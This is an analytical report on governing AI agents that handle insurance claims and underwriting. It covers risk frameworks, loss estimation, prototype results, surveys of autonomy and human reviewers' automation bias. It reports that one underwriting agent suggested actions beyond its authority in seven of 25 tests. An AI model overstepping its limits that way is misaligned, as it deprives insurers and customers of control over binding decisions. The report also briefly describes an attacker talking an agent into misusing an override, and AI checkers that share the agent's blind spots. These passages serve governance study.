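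The Actuaries Institute and UTS Human Technology Institute recommend that whoever deploys an AI system should not be the only judge of its risks. At the hypothetical insurer, the head of claims would be accountable for the agent, and the chief risk officer would have the authority to stop the agent even if the head of claims objected. Internal auditors would check that the agent still did only what the insurer had approved, and would ask questions if, for example, an agent approved to pay claims of up to €500 was now paying €5,000.

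The institutes treat AI as amplifying existing risks. A prompt injection attack stays on the cyber risk register under the head of security, while unfair treatment of claimants stays with compliance. Each entry also carries an AI tag, so the board can see all the firm's AI risks in one report. This keeps each problem with people who understand it, and the common report makes it less likely that five departments each see one small risk and nobody sees the total.

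The guidance includes a form that scores a system from 1 to 4 on six dimensions: data sensitivity, impact of decisions, autonomy, scale, dependence on the supplier and regulatory exposure. The highest score sets the risk tier. The burst pipe agent would score 4 on scale because it affects more than 100,000 people, so it would fall into the critical tier even if every other score were 2. That tier requires board approval before deployment, continuous monitoring and an incident response plan. A trial on 90 claims would score 1 on scale but could still be critical if the agent acted with little or no review. The business completes the form, the risk function validates it, and internal audit tests whether staff apply it consistently. These checks reduce the danger of self-grading, which also affects EIOPA's proportionality test.

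The institutes list controls for four uses: internal productivity tools, customer chatbots, credit decisions and claims processing. For chatbots, they suggest blocking answers that amount to financial advice and giving customers an accessible way to reach a person. Credit models need tests for indirect discrimination and explanations that a rejected applicant can understand. For claims, the institutes suggest measuring accuracy separately by claim type, value and claimant group, comparing the system's results with human assessments of a sample of claims, and testing every model update before it goes live. They call the lists a menu, so an insurer could claim to follow the guidance without adopting the control that would have caught the burst pipe error.

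The institutes oppose blanket human review, but their claims list includes a person in the loop for decisions that significantly affect customers' rights, which probably covers refusing to pay for a ruined kitchen. For other decisions, they would base the level of oversight on how much harm an error does, how easily someone would notice it, how many outputs the system produces, and whether the customer can challenge or reverse the result.

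### Estimating losses with the FAIR method

Many financial firms rate operational risks on a heat map, a grid coloured by rough likelihood and impact. A red square may represent a loss of €1 million or €50 million. The institutes propose a method based on Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which came from cyber security and estimates a range of financial losses.

The analyst first identifies a threat and estimates how often it will occur. She then asks what makes the system vulnerable, what loss event could follow and how much it might cost. Finally, she estimates how far controls would reduce the frequency or size of the loss. The institutes apply these five stages to a financial firm's chatbot and to a bank's AI agent, which can open and close accounts, grant hardship arrangements and start transfers. The amounts are presumably in Australian dollars.

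| Stage | Chatbot | Bank agent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A customer manipulates it into giving unauthorised financial guidance, with 2–5 attempts a month | An attacker tries to bypass an identity check or start a transfer, with a low single-digit number of credible attempts a quarter at launch |
| Vulnerability | High, because input and output filters are weak | High if the model can authorise the action itself, and much lower behind a separate fixed check |
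| Loss event | 10–25% chance a quarter | "Moderate" chance per successful attempt, with no percentage |
| Loss distribution | $500,000 to $5 million per incident | $250,000 to more than $10 million per incident |
| Controls | Reduce the chance to 1–3% a quarter and the loss to $100,000–$1 million | Reduce the frequency to "low", with transaction limits capping the loss |

If the chatbot has at most one incident a quarter, multiplying the low ends of its ranges gives an expected loss of $50,000 a quarter, and multiplying the high ends gives $1.25 million. With controls, the same calculation gives $1,000 and $30,000 respectively. The institutes expect most incidents to fall near the bottom of the cost range, so the high figures overstate the average loss. On these numbers, controls cut the expected loss by a factor of more than 40, but the institutes cite no test that supports such a large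 reduction. They describe the bank figures as illustrative and say a bank should replace them with its own data.

The bank example supports built-in limits mainly through the reasoning behind one control, the "deterministic authorisation boundary" that the institutes recommend. This is a set of fixed checks outside the model that must approve any irreversible action, such as a large transfer. The checks run as fast as the agent acts, and a message that deceives the model doesn't change them. But suppose the bank adds a manual override that the agent can use for hardship requests outside office hours. An attacker who talks the agent into using it partly bypasses the boundary, and the possible loss rises back towards $10 million. An insurer could create the same weakness by letting its claims agent exceed the payment limit in emergencies.

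FAIR is less suited to wrongly refused claims because it measures the insurer's losses. In the earlier example, the agent wrongly refuses 200 customers before the insurer finds the fault. If each is owed €3,950, they are owed €790,000 in total. If only 5% complain and succeed, the insurer pays €39,500 and keeps €750,500. The institutes include customer compensation among the costs, but the insurer pays it only after somebody discovers the error. An insurer using the method for claims should therefore estimate customers' losses separately, whether or not they complain.

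### What the general frameworks require of agents

The two institutes expect readers to know two frameworks, neither of which is specific to insurance or agents. The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary guidance on governing, mapping, measuring and managing AI risks. ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An organisation can pay an independent auditor to certify that it meets the standard.

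Singapore launched a framework specifically for AI agents on 22 January, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). It addresses risks such as one agent's error spreading to others that rely on its output, according to Inside Privacy's *Singapore Issues Governance and Security Guidance for Agentic AI*. The framework is guidance for organisations in any industry and is separate from the draft guidelines of Singapore's financial supervisor.

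| Subject | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | No specific limits for agents | The organisation chooses controls after assessing its risks | Only the tools and data the agent needs, with a unique identity linked to a supervising agent or user |
| Human role | Defined and documented oversight | Assigned roles and responsibilities | Human approval at significant checkpoints |
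| Faults in use | A way to deactivate the system, with responsibility assigned | Monitoring, repairs and event logs | A way to take a malfunctioning agent offline |

The entries for Singapore are based on Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* and FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. FutureCIO also mentions baseline testing and restricting agents to an approved list of services.

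An insurer could satisfy the NIST framework or obtain an ISO certificate and still give its AI claims agent the access of a senior handler, if it judged the risk acceptable in its own assessment. Singapore's framework would make that choice harder to defend, though the insurer still decides which checkpoints are significant. None of the three sets a payment limit or requires a person to approve every claim refusal. They are most useful for deciding who must set such limits and what evidence that person should keep.

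### Three prototypes in underwriting

Three research prototypes provide some evidence on whether built-in checks improve an AI system's decisions. All three concern applications for business insurance, and their teams tested them on synthetic cases.

In *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting*, Richardson, Meyers and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline for small-business policies. They had a language model write a 143-page underwriting guidebook and created 635 applications covering 127 types of business. The correct answer for each application was to accept it, reject it or refer it to a person. Reviewers checked the applications and answers by hand.

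The simplest version gave the application to a single model with fixed instructions. Another added relevant passages from the guidebook. The full pipeline used three agents to compare the application with the guidebook, look for missing facts in simulated outside records, and combine facts when a rule required a calculation. For example, if a shop used half of its 14,000 square feet for groceries and the limit for grocery space was 5,000, the pipeline had to calculate the grocery area, 7,000 square feet, before it could reject the application. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions with GPT-5.2, the more capable of the two models tested.

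| Type of application | Single model | Model with guidebook passages | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all the rules | 96.9% | 95.3% | 100.0% |
| Openly breaks one rule | 84.3% | 83.5% | 81.9% |
| Requires combining facts | 70.1% | 66.1% | 78.0% |
| Missing fact available elsewhere | 80.3% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
| Missing fact unavailable | 56.7% | 53.5% | 84.3% |
| All applications | 77.6% | 76.9% | 86.5% |

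The full pipeline improved most on cases that should have been referred, but it still accepted or rejected 20 of the 127 applications that lacked a decisive fact. It was slightly worse than the single model at spotting openly broken rules, a task ordinary code can often do.

The full pipeline was right 85.1% of the time with GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, compared with 77.6% for the larger model alone. The checks therefore made more difference than the better model did, though part of the improvement may have come from outside records that the single model could not access. The full pipeline took an average of 4.72 seconds per application, compared with 1.64 for the single model, a delay few applicants would notice.

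Roy and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, tested an agent that criticises its own recommendation. The agent drafts a decision, and a second copy of the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, acts as a sceptical reviewer, checking it for unsupported facts and broken guidelines. The agent may revise its draft once. It can only read data and make recommendations, and an underwriter must approve any binding decision.

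Roy and Singh tested the agent on 500 cases from a dataset in which Snorkel AI, a data company, simulated an insurer and thousands of business customers. Experienced underwriters had validated the cases. With the critic, the agent matched the experts' decision in 96% of cases, up from 92% without it. Unsupported claims appeared in 3.8% of cases, down from 11.3%, and the number of risky applications that the agent wrongly recommended accepting fell from 18 to five. Accuracy rose from 85% to 93% in complex cases, but only from 98% to 99% in simple ones.

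The median processing time rose from 15 to 20 minutes, and the estimated model cost from $0.29 to $0.55 per case. Manual work took 120 minutes, and its accuracy was 100% by definition, because the experts' decisions defined the correct answers. Roy and Singh regard their results as an upper limit on what to expect from real submissions, which are messier.

In 25 separate tests of its authority, the agent suggested actions beyond its powers seven times without a critic and never with one. The output format had no field for a binding action, so even those seven suggestions could not bind the insurer, and this protection would remain if the critic failed.

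The third prototype, described in *Governing the Edge* (Singh and Bhowmick, 2026), is built around fixed rules. It connects several agents in a workflow with ten underwriting rules. Ordinary code enforces six of them as hard stops, and a language model assesses the other four, which are warnings. An application can't reach the pricing agent until it has passed the compliance check. A small model on the insurer's own equipment reads the sensitive documents, while a cloud model receives only anonymised scores.

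They compared the workflow with a single cloud model and with a simple sequence of agents that checked compliance only at the end. On 20 synthetic scenarios, for which one expert set the correct answers, the workflow was right 70% of the time, the single model 75% and the simple sequence 30%. The workflow and the simple sequence both enforced all six hard stops, but the simple sequence got every other scenario wrong. The single model enforced five of the six. In the case it missed, it quoted a courier firm a premium of $5,200 without mentioning that the firm's main driver had three serious violations in three years.

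These results support fixed rules for clear prohibitions but not for the rest of underwriting. The workflow was right in only two of the six scenarios involving warnings, while the single model was right in three. The workflow also took an average of 268.8 seconds, compared with 6.4 for the single model. Six hard stops are too few to establish reliability, because a system that failed 39% of the time would still pass all six about once in 20 attempts. The outside databases were also stand-ins that returned random data, so the tests don't establish that the prototype can check an applicant against real records.

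### When the checker shares the agent's faults

The main objection to built-in controls is that an AI checker may make the same mistakes as the AI it checks. Roy and Singh's agent and critic run on the same model and read the same documents. In one case the property had a daycare centre, which triggered a special underwriting rule, and neither the agent nor the critic fully recognised it.

The critic caught 87% of genuine problems overall. If it did equally well on every kind of error, 100 wrong claim decisions a day would fall to 13. But suppose 20 of those errors come from treating any mention of corrosion as proof of a slow leak, and the critic makes the same mistake. It would approve all 20, however well it did on the others. Using another supplier's model might help, but the two models may have been trained on much of the same text. A blurred scan that turned "not long-standing" into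 "long-standing" would also mislead both.

This objection partly applies to the Actuaries Institute and UTS Human Technology Institute. They value the authorisation boundary because it is independent of the AI system, yet they say it may include AI agents that validate the decision. Any part of the boundary that relies on such an agent is less independent.

Supporters of built-in controls reply that fixed rules and human reviews of sampled claims don't depend on the checking model. A program that compares two names gives the same result however the agent interprets a plumber's report. A person who reviews a random sample of claims from the original documents, without seeing the agent's summary, can find an error that both the agent and the checking model made, provided the sample is large enough to include it.

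The reply is convincing only if the rules also use data obtained independently of the AI. In Singh and Bhowmick's prototype, the hard stops read fields that a language model has extracted from the application. If the model records one serious driving violation when there were three, a correctly applied rule will still let the driver through. Singh and Bhowmick plan to use verified outside records instead. The hypothetical insurer could take policy dates from its own database and the account holder's name from the bank.

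The cause of the leak is harder to check, because no database records how long water was escaping under the customer's sink. Software can stop the agent from sending the refusal by itself, but someone has to read the plumber's report or phone the plumber to check the reason for it independently.

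## How much autonomy insurers have put into production

A rule that someone must read the plumber's report before a refusal goes out matters most at insurers whose AI would otherwise refuse claims alone. If few insurers allow that, the lag in controls is mostly a forecast and they still have time to improve them, but if many do, customers are already exposed. Most surveys don't measure how many do, because they count any company that uses AI, whether its staff tidy up emails with a chatbot or its software refuses claims on its own.

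### What US insurers told their regulators

The best data come from US state regulators, who used their legal power to examine insurers and surveyed four lines of business between 2021 and 2025. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) compares the results. The health figure below comes from *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025).

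| Line of business | Survey year | Insurers that answered | Use, plan to use or are exploring AI | Did GLMs count as AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2021 | 193 | 88% | No |
| Home | 2022–23 | 194 | 70% | No |
| Life | 2023 | 161 | 58% | Yes |
| Health | 2024–25 | 93 | 92% | Yes |

The last column matters because a health insurer with nothing more advanced than a GLM, a kind of pricing formula insurers have used for decades, could answer yes. Cole and colleagues' 84% for health is the share already using AI, so it isn't comparable with the figures for the other lines. Their table also shows 128 life insurers using, planning or exploring AI in marketing but only 94 reporting any interest in AI, so the two numbers can't both be counts of companies.

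These percentages don't show who makes the decision. Regulators asked about that separately, using three levels. In "automation" the model acts without human intervention, in "augmentation" it suggests an answer and a person decides, and in "support" it provides information but no suggestion.

According to the NAIC, car insurers often used models to assign claims to handlers automatically, but tended to use them only as advice to a person when deciding how much to pay. A person still handles a claim that is assigned wrongly, though the customer may wait longer.

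Home insurers gave AI even less authority over claims. *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis* (Gaffney, 2023) reports that 44 of the 194 companies used it to sort incoming claims, but only two used it to determine settlement amounts. A couple were researching using it to approve or refuse claims. The burst pipe agent would have had far more autonomy than the AI these insurers were using.

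Underwriting was more automated. About half of the home insurers' underwriting models ran without human involvement, and their main uses included declining applicants. Gaffney groups models that declined applicants automatically with models that informed a person's decision, so the number of automatic refusals is unknown. He also warns that the detailed answers on underwriting are less credible because fewer companies used advanced models there. Even so, these answers are the clearest official sign that some insurers had automated adverse decisions before AI agents became common. Common inputs included roof data and defects that software had found in images, so an insurer could turn down a homeowner because a model mistook a shadow for a missing tile.

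The most detailed answers on autonomy are in the NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, based on responses due in January 2025. Regulators asked companies what percentage of their AI algorithms, excluding generalized linear models, operated at each level of autonomy. Of 84 companies, 54 said that none ran without human intervention. Another 27 put the share at 5% or less, and three put it at 20% or more.

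Fourteen companies assigned all their algorithms to an "other" category, and some respondents explained that they didn't use AI for decisions. Excluding those 14 companies leaves 70, of which 30 (43%) let at least some algorithms run alone.

One respondent called the question "very poorly worded" and asked whether regulators meant the number of decisions or their impact. The objection is fair. If an insurer has 20 algorithms, and one of them approves 8,000 of its 10,000 daily claims without human involvement, the insurer would report 5% automation by counting algorithms, even though 80% of its claims are decided automatically.

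The number of independent answers may also be smaller than it looks. Twenty-one companies gave exactly 5%, and some written answers appear several times word for word, which suggests that sister companies copied a response from their group.

### What European and British authorities found

EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) covers 347 insurers in 25 countries, surveyed in 2025. Together they write an estimated 80% of EU premiums, according to a summary by the consultancy iason, *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills* (2026). Nearly two-thirds of the insurers were using generative AI, but most were still testing it in proofs of concept.

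DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) adds that 64% of the uses were internal, such as extracting data from documents and helping programmers. The other 36% were customer-facing, which fits APRA's observation that AI is moving into work with customers. But this split is a poor guide to autonomy, because an internal tool that extracts the cause of a leak from a plumber's report can determine whether a claim succeeds, while a customer-facing chatbot might only explain opening hours.

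In the UK, the Bank of England and the FCA published a survey of almost 120 financial firms in November 2024. About 75% of the firms used AI, compared with 95% of the insurers. Firms said that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. These last two figures cover all the firms, not just the insurers. As in the American health survey, each use counts once, however many decisions it involves.

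### What the industry surveys add

Companies that sell automation have asked insurers more directly about AI agents. Sapiens, which sells software to insurers, commissioned a study from the research firm Research in Finance and presented it in London on 7 October 2026. According to Beinsure's *Sapiens Insurance AI Maturity Index* (2026), 87% of insurers prioritise agentic AI and 16% have adopted it, while 67% of respondents expect AI in insurance to operate fully autonomously within two to three years.

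The 16% adoption figure is more useful, because an insurer can call something a priority without spending any money on it. But the 16% could include an insurer whose only agent updates customers' addresses, so it doesn't measure how many insurers let agents decide claims.

Sapiens also places 25% of insurers in its top category, "Autonomous Leaders". The categories reflect cloud adoption, data strategy, AI governance and workforce policies, so an insurer could be an Autonomous Leader while its handlers approve every claim. If only 16% of insurers have adopted agentic AI, at least 36% of the Autonomous Leaders haven't.

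Camunda, another seller of automation software, published its own report on agents in 2026. Insurance Post's *Agentic AI vision fails to match reality for two-thirds of insurance firms* reports that 65% of insurers admitted a gap between their plans for agents and their current position. It also reports that 69% of organisations in general use AI agents, but that only 11% of agentic use cases had reached production in the period the research covered.

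Those two figures can both be true. If 69 out of 100 organisations use agents and each of the 69 has ten projects, an 11% rate means about 76 of the 690 projects are in production. Those 76 could be spread across all 69 organisations, or eight organisations could have all of them while the rest are still testing. A supervisor can't tell from either percentage how many companies have agents at work.

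The gap between Camunda's 69% and Sapiens's 16% has several likely causes. Camunda's figure covers organisations generally, while Sapiens asked only about insurers. Companies may count pilots as use but not as adoption, and people disagree about what an agent is. Some would count as an agent an assistant that looks up a policy and drafts a reply, even if a handler sends it.

The sponsors also have an interest in the result, because a survey that finds great ambition and little progress helps them sell the software insurers lack. The numbers may still be accurate, but a forecast of full autonomy within three years deserves less weight than a count of systems already in use.

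Decerto's *AI Claims Decisioning Framework 2026*, a much smaller survey of ordinary claims work that also comes from a software company, asked 20 US claims leaders how their companies make decisions. Eleven described a mostly manual process in which an adjuster reviews every claim. Six said software routed claims but people made every meaningful decision. The other three said their companies used AI to score or flag claims. Twenty people are too few to represent the US market, and the three whose companies used AI all held technology or digital roles, so they may have described their systems more favourably than an adjuster would.

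### Automatic approval and automatic refusal

Automation is less dangerous to customers if it can only approve requests, because the insurer pays for a wrong approval. US health insurers appear to use AI much more for approvals than for denials. The NAIC asked 76 companies that sell individual policies about prior authorisation, in which a patient needs the insurer's consent before treatment. Of these, 29 had AI in production to review requests for possible approval, and four had it in production to review them for possible denial. One insurer wrote that its model was meant either to approve a request or to send it to a person, and "NOT to deny authorizations".

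The report's summary puts the share of companies using AI to deny such requests at 12%, but that includes companies that were only planning or exploring it. Four companies, about 5%, had a system in production. The data are also rough. Elsewhere the report lists only 18 companies with AI in production anywhere in prior authorisation, which is hard to reconcile with 29 in the individual market alone. Better data would probably still show a large difference between approvals and denials.

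The survey doesn't weight insurers by the number of requests they handle, so four companies could still affect many patients. Some insurers may also have changed their systems since they answered, because California's ban on refusals by AI was just taking effect at the time.

Decerto claims that fully automatic processing works for approvals in the United States, while refusals and reduced payments go to a person "by regulatory design". That is roughly right for medical decisions in states such as California. It is too strong for property claims, such as one for a burst pipe, because the Model Bulletin addresses how far people take part in decisions but doesn't require that a person make the decision to refuse a claim.

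An automatic approval can also hurt the customer if it pays too little. When the agent offers €2,900 for the €4,200 kitchen repair, the insurer records the claim as approved without human involvement. The reduced payment is still an adverse decision, so an insurer that promises never to refuse a claim automatically should also say whether a person reviews reduced payments.

### Four systems in use

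Insurers' own descriptions of named systems give more detail than the surveys. The table compares three systems at Allianz with the one UnitedHealth described in court in 2026.

| System | Task | Completed without a person | Who decides refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allianz, Project Nemo (Australia) | Spoiled-food claims of up to AUD 500 | None, because a person confirms each payout | Experienced handlers |
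| Allianz, pet insurance (Germany) | Reading invoices and checking them against the policy | 49.7% of claims in 2025 | Staff in low-confidence cases; the 49.7% doesn't separate payments from refusals |
| Allianz, Insurance Copilot | Flagging points that a handler might miss | None | The handler |
| UnitedHealth, nH Predict | Predicting how long a patient will need care after a hospital stay | None; about 2,000 care coordinators may approve care | About 122 doctors |

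The pet insurance figure is the most useful in the table because it counts finished claims. The four systems may not be typical, because companies choose which systems to publicise, and a pilot in which a person makes the final decision is better publicity than software that declines applicants. UnitedHealth's account is also part of its defence in a lawsuit over whether doctors really decide, so the patients in that case dispute its entry in the last column.

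An insurer with "none" in the third column may still rely heavily on automation, as Cigna's PxDx shows. A medical director signed every refusal, so Cigna could have classed the system as augmentation, even though each signature took 1.2 seconds. Surveys that accept the insurer's own label will miss this kind of automation.

### Whether governance has kept up

The danger of a given amount of autonomy depends on the controls around it, and surveys of governance give mixed results. Nearly 92% of US health insurers told the NAIC that they had governance principles modelled on its own, but fewer had put practical checks in place. Humphreys reports that 63 companies tested for model drift and that 59 of 84 audited their AI models; the other 25 were running or preparing unaudited models. One insurer in the NAIC survey described a more unusual check, timing its reviewers' decisions to detect automation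 bias.

Nearly half of the European insurers surveyed had a dedicated AI policy, almost double the share in 2023, according to GRC Report's *EIOPA Survey Highlights Rapid but Measured Generative AI Adoption*. Since 65% were using generative AI, at least 15% of all those surveyed were using it without such a policy, though some of them may cover AI adequately in their general IT rules. EIOPA's chair, Petra Hielkema, welcomed the gradual pace of adoption and said insurers were scaling up with strong human oversight.

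The Australian figures are less reassuring, but they come from only 27 directors and senior executives in financial services, who responded in August 2025 as part of a survey of 419 organisations. The Actuaries Institute and UTS Human Technology Institute attached the results to their guidance.

| Answer | Respondents out of 27 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uses AI now | 25 | 93% |
| Monitors the performance of its AI, periodically or continuously | 12 | 44% |
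| Puts AI risks on the risk register | 8 | 30% |
| Has a risk appetite statement for AI | 6 | 22% |
| Has specific redress for decisions made by AI | 6 | 22% |
| Rates its management of AI risks as effective | 20 | 74% |

At least eight of the 20 who called their risk management effective reported no monitoring, so the basis for their confidence is unclear. This matches what APRA found when it examined large firms.

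The institutes treat these results as directional. Even if the 27 were a random sample, the true share that monitors its AI could plausibly be from about 28% to 63%, and the sample mixes insurers with banks and pension funds. The question also asked which processes respondents were aware of, and a board member may not know about a dashboard in the claims department. It is a separate problem if a board doesn't know whether its company monitors AI.

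### What the evidence supports, and the missing figure

The lag in controls over AI agents that decide claims alone still looks mostly like a prediction. Sapiens found that 16% of insurers had adopted agents for any purpose, and the AM Best analyst who spoke to US regulators in August 2026 thought that most were in early pilots.

Supervisors' concerns about monitoring already apply to automation simpler than AI agents. Some home insurers were probably declining applicants automatically by 2023, and Allianz completes almost half of its German pet claims without human involvement. But most of the automation that insurers report in claims is for sorting, advice and small payments, where mistakes cost less.

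The official data may understate current use. Car insurers answered in 2021, before generative AI was widely available, and health insurers answered in January 2025. An insurer could have moved from a pilot to full production several times since then.

The share of decisions completed without human review, broken down by type and value, would show how much autonomy insurers have put into production. A single total isn't enough because it doesn't show which decisions are automated. Suppose two insurers each make 10,000 claim decisions a day and complete 4,900 of them without human review. Both would report 49%, even if one automated only approvals and the other automated 4,500 approvals and 400 refusals.

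The value of automated claims matters as well as their number, because these claims tend to be small. If the 4,900 automated decisions concern claims averaging €80 and the other 5,100 concern claims averaging €2,000, software decides 49% of the claims but less than 4% of their total value. A supervisor might not worry about the insurer's solvency in that case, but would still need to know how many valid small claims the software refused in order to protect customers.

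Regulators could collect these figures without seeing how any model works. Cole and colleagues propose adding an AI supplement to the annual statements that US insurers already file, so that regulators could follow changes from year to year. The questionnaire that states tested in 2026 asks for the number of AI systems, and states could add a count of decisions. Insurers would also need a common definition of human review, because without one Cigna could have reported that a person reviewed all 300,000 of its refusals. The definition would need to require at least that the reviewer opened the claimant's documents and could change the result.

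## Whether human reviewers catch errors at volume

A handler who opens every document and has the power to change the result can still miss an error. She may have too little time, or she may trust the AI agent's answer over the plumber's report. Laws that require a human decision and thresholds that escalate doubtful cases both depend on the handler noticing errors.

### How many cases a team can review

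Suppose the hypothetical insurer escalates 5% of its 10,000 daily decisions and a handler needs 12 minutes to review each one. Reviewing those 500 cases takes 100 hours a day. If each handler has six productive hours a day after meetings, breaks and phone calls, the insurer needs 17 handlers.

That leaves almost no slack. If one reviewer is ill, the other 16 can handle 480 cases, and 20 wait until the next day. If claims triple and the insurer hires nobody, 1,500 cases arrive each day. The team can keep to 12 minutes a case and fall behind by 990 cases a day, or finish them all by spending about four minutes on each.

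An insurer could truthfully report that a person reviewed every escalated claim whether the reviewer took 12 minutes over each one or four. A reviewer with 12 minutes can read the plumber's report, the quote and the policy wording, and perhaps phone the plumber, but in four minutes she can only read the AI agent's summary and glance at one document.

Delays grow before the team reaches its limit because cases don't arrive evenly, and the team needs spare capacity to absorb a busy day. Its utilisation, the number of arriving cases divided by the number it can handle, is 500 out of 510 a day, or 98%. If 50 extra cases arrive one Monday, the team has room for only ten of them a day and needs five days to catch up. If it normally received 408 cases a day, it would have room for another 102 and would catch up in half a day.

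The table shows the average time a case waits for one of the 17 reviewers, calculated with Erlang C, a standard formula for teams that share one queue. The formula assumes that cases arrive at random and that review times vary widely around the average of 12 minutes.

| Escalated cases a day | Utilisation | Average wait before review, in working time |
|---|---|---|
| 408 | 80% | 1 minute |
| 459 | 90% | 4 minutes |
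| 485 | 95% | 11 minutes |
| 500 | 98% | 33 minutes |
| 505 | 99% | 69 minutes |
| 510 or more | 100% or more | No limit, because the queue keeps growing |

Going from 408 cases to 459 adds three minutes to the average wait, while going from 500 to 505 adds 36. Few customers would mind waiting an extra hour for a decision. The danger is that managers will respond to a growing queue with the easiest remedies, which are to shorten the reviews or change the threshold so that the agent escalates fewer cases. Both would improve the waiting times in a monthly report.

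### Errors that never reach a reviewer

The agent decides the other 9,500 cases alone. At an error rate of 1%, 95 of those decisions are wrong each day, and 285 are wrong once the volume triples. Better reviewers can't reduce these numbers, because they never see those cases. If the escalated cases have the same error rate, a team that never made a mistake would correct only five of the 100 daily errors at the original volume.

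Escalation catches more errors if it selects decisions that are likely to be wrong. If 20% of the 500 escalated decisions were wrong, reviewers would see 100 errors a day, and a team that caught all of them would correct slightly more than half of the total of 195. An insurer may therefore reduce errors as much by improving its escalation rule as by improving its reviewers.

The assumed 1% error rate is plausible for a mix of claims but low for difficult ones. *AI-Based Claims Handling*, a working paper from the University of St. Gallen, reports that language models were close to perfect on simple insurance claims and up to 94% accurate on claims involving several parties and policies. At 94%, 500 complex claims would contain 30 errors. The models often outperformed people, so human handlers would have made mistakes too.

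Some errors are also invisible in a single file. *Beyond the Binary Gender Bias in LLM Evaluated Insurance Claims* (2026) argues that a biased language model would apply its bias to every claim. A reviewer is unlikely to object to a settlement that is 4% too low, because it looks reasonable on its own.

### What happens when the AI's advice is wrong

The closest evidence to insurance claims work comes from public benefits, where caseworkers also apply complicated rules to individual circumstances. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food stamps. Thirty-one worked without help and got 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question and got 70% right on average. The researchers had fixed the suggestions in advance to vary the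 chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100%.

That average does not show what happened when the suggestion was wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
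| All | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

The results on the easy questions are the most worrying. Caseworkers working alone answered these correctly three quarters of the time, so many of those who saw a wrong suggestion probably knew enough to reject it. Caseworkers also couldn't tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

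The researchers asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, which made errors harder to catch than at a claims desk, where a handler can open the plumber's report, though a handler with four minutes may not. Almost 37% of participants failed a check of whether they were reading the instructions closely. The researchers kept them in the main results because caseworkers also face competing demands on their attention on the job.

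People trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For 22 of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. They put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other 22 physicians.

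If the whole gap came from the three cases with errors, accuracy on those cases fell by about 29 percentage points. The effect on physicians who read the flawed advice was probably larger, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

The evidence on time pressure is less clear. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* reports that high workload, complex tasks and limited time make automation bias more likely. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested this with pathologists, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice moved an expert from the correct side of a 25% threshold to the wrong side. In another 29, correct advice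 moved an expert from the wrong side to the correct one.

Under time pressure, experts still gave in to wrong advice in about 7% of assessments, but those who did made larger errors. There were too few such cases to draw a firm statistical conclusion. The 7% also understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because it is a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right.

Earlier studies found larger effects. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI rating. When the AI was wrong, inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 19.8% of the time, down from 79.7%. Even very experienced readers dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%.

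People also reject correct AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment with members of the US Military Academy and the general public. One group followed wrong AI advice in only 3.9% of cases and the other in 9.0%, and both were more likely to reject correct advice than to follow wrong advice. At an insurer, a reviewer who rejects correct advice might overturn a correct refusal or delay a payment the agent had calculated properly.

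The setting probably explains part of the difference. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Several of the nine used online workers who had no knowledge of the task and no stake in it. The bias was much weaker or absent in studies where experts did work close to their real jobs. That is encouraging for claims handlers, though the Los Angeles caseworkers were also professionals answering questions about their own field.

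### What makes reviewers more careful

Warnings about particular cases can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training judged six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Physicians who also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The rating was an average from three language models of different families, so it would help less with a mistake all three shared.

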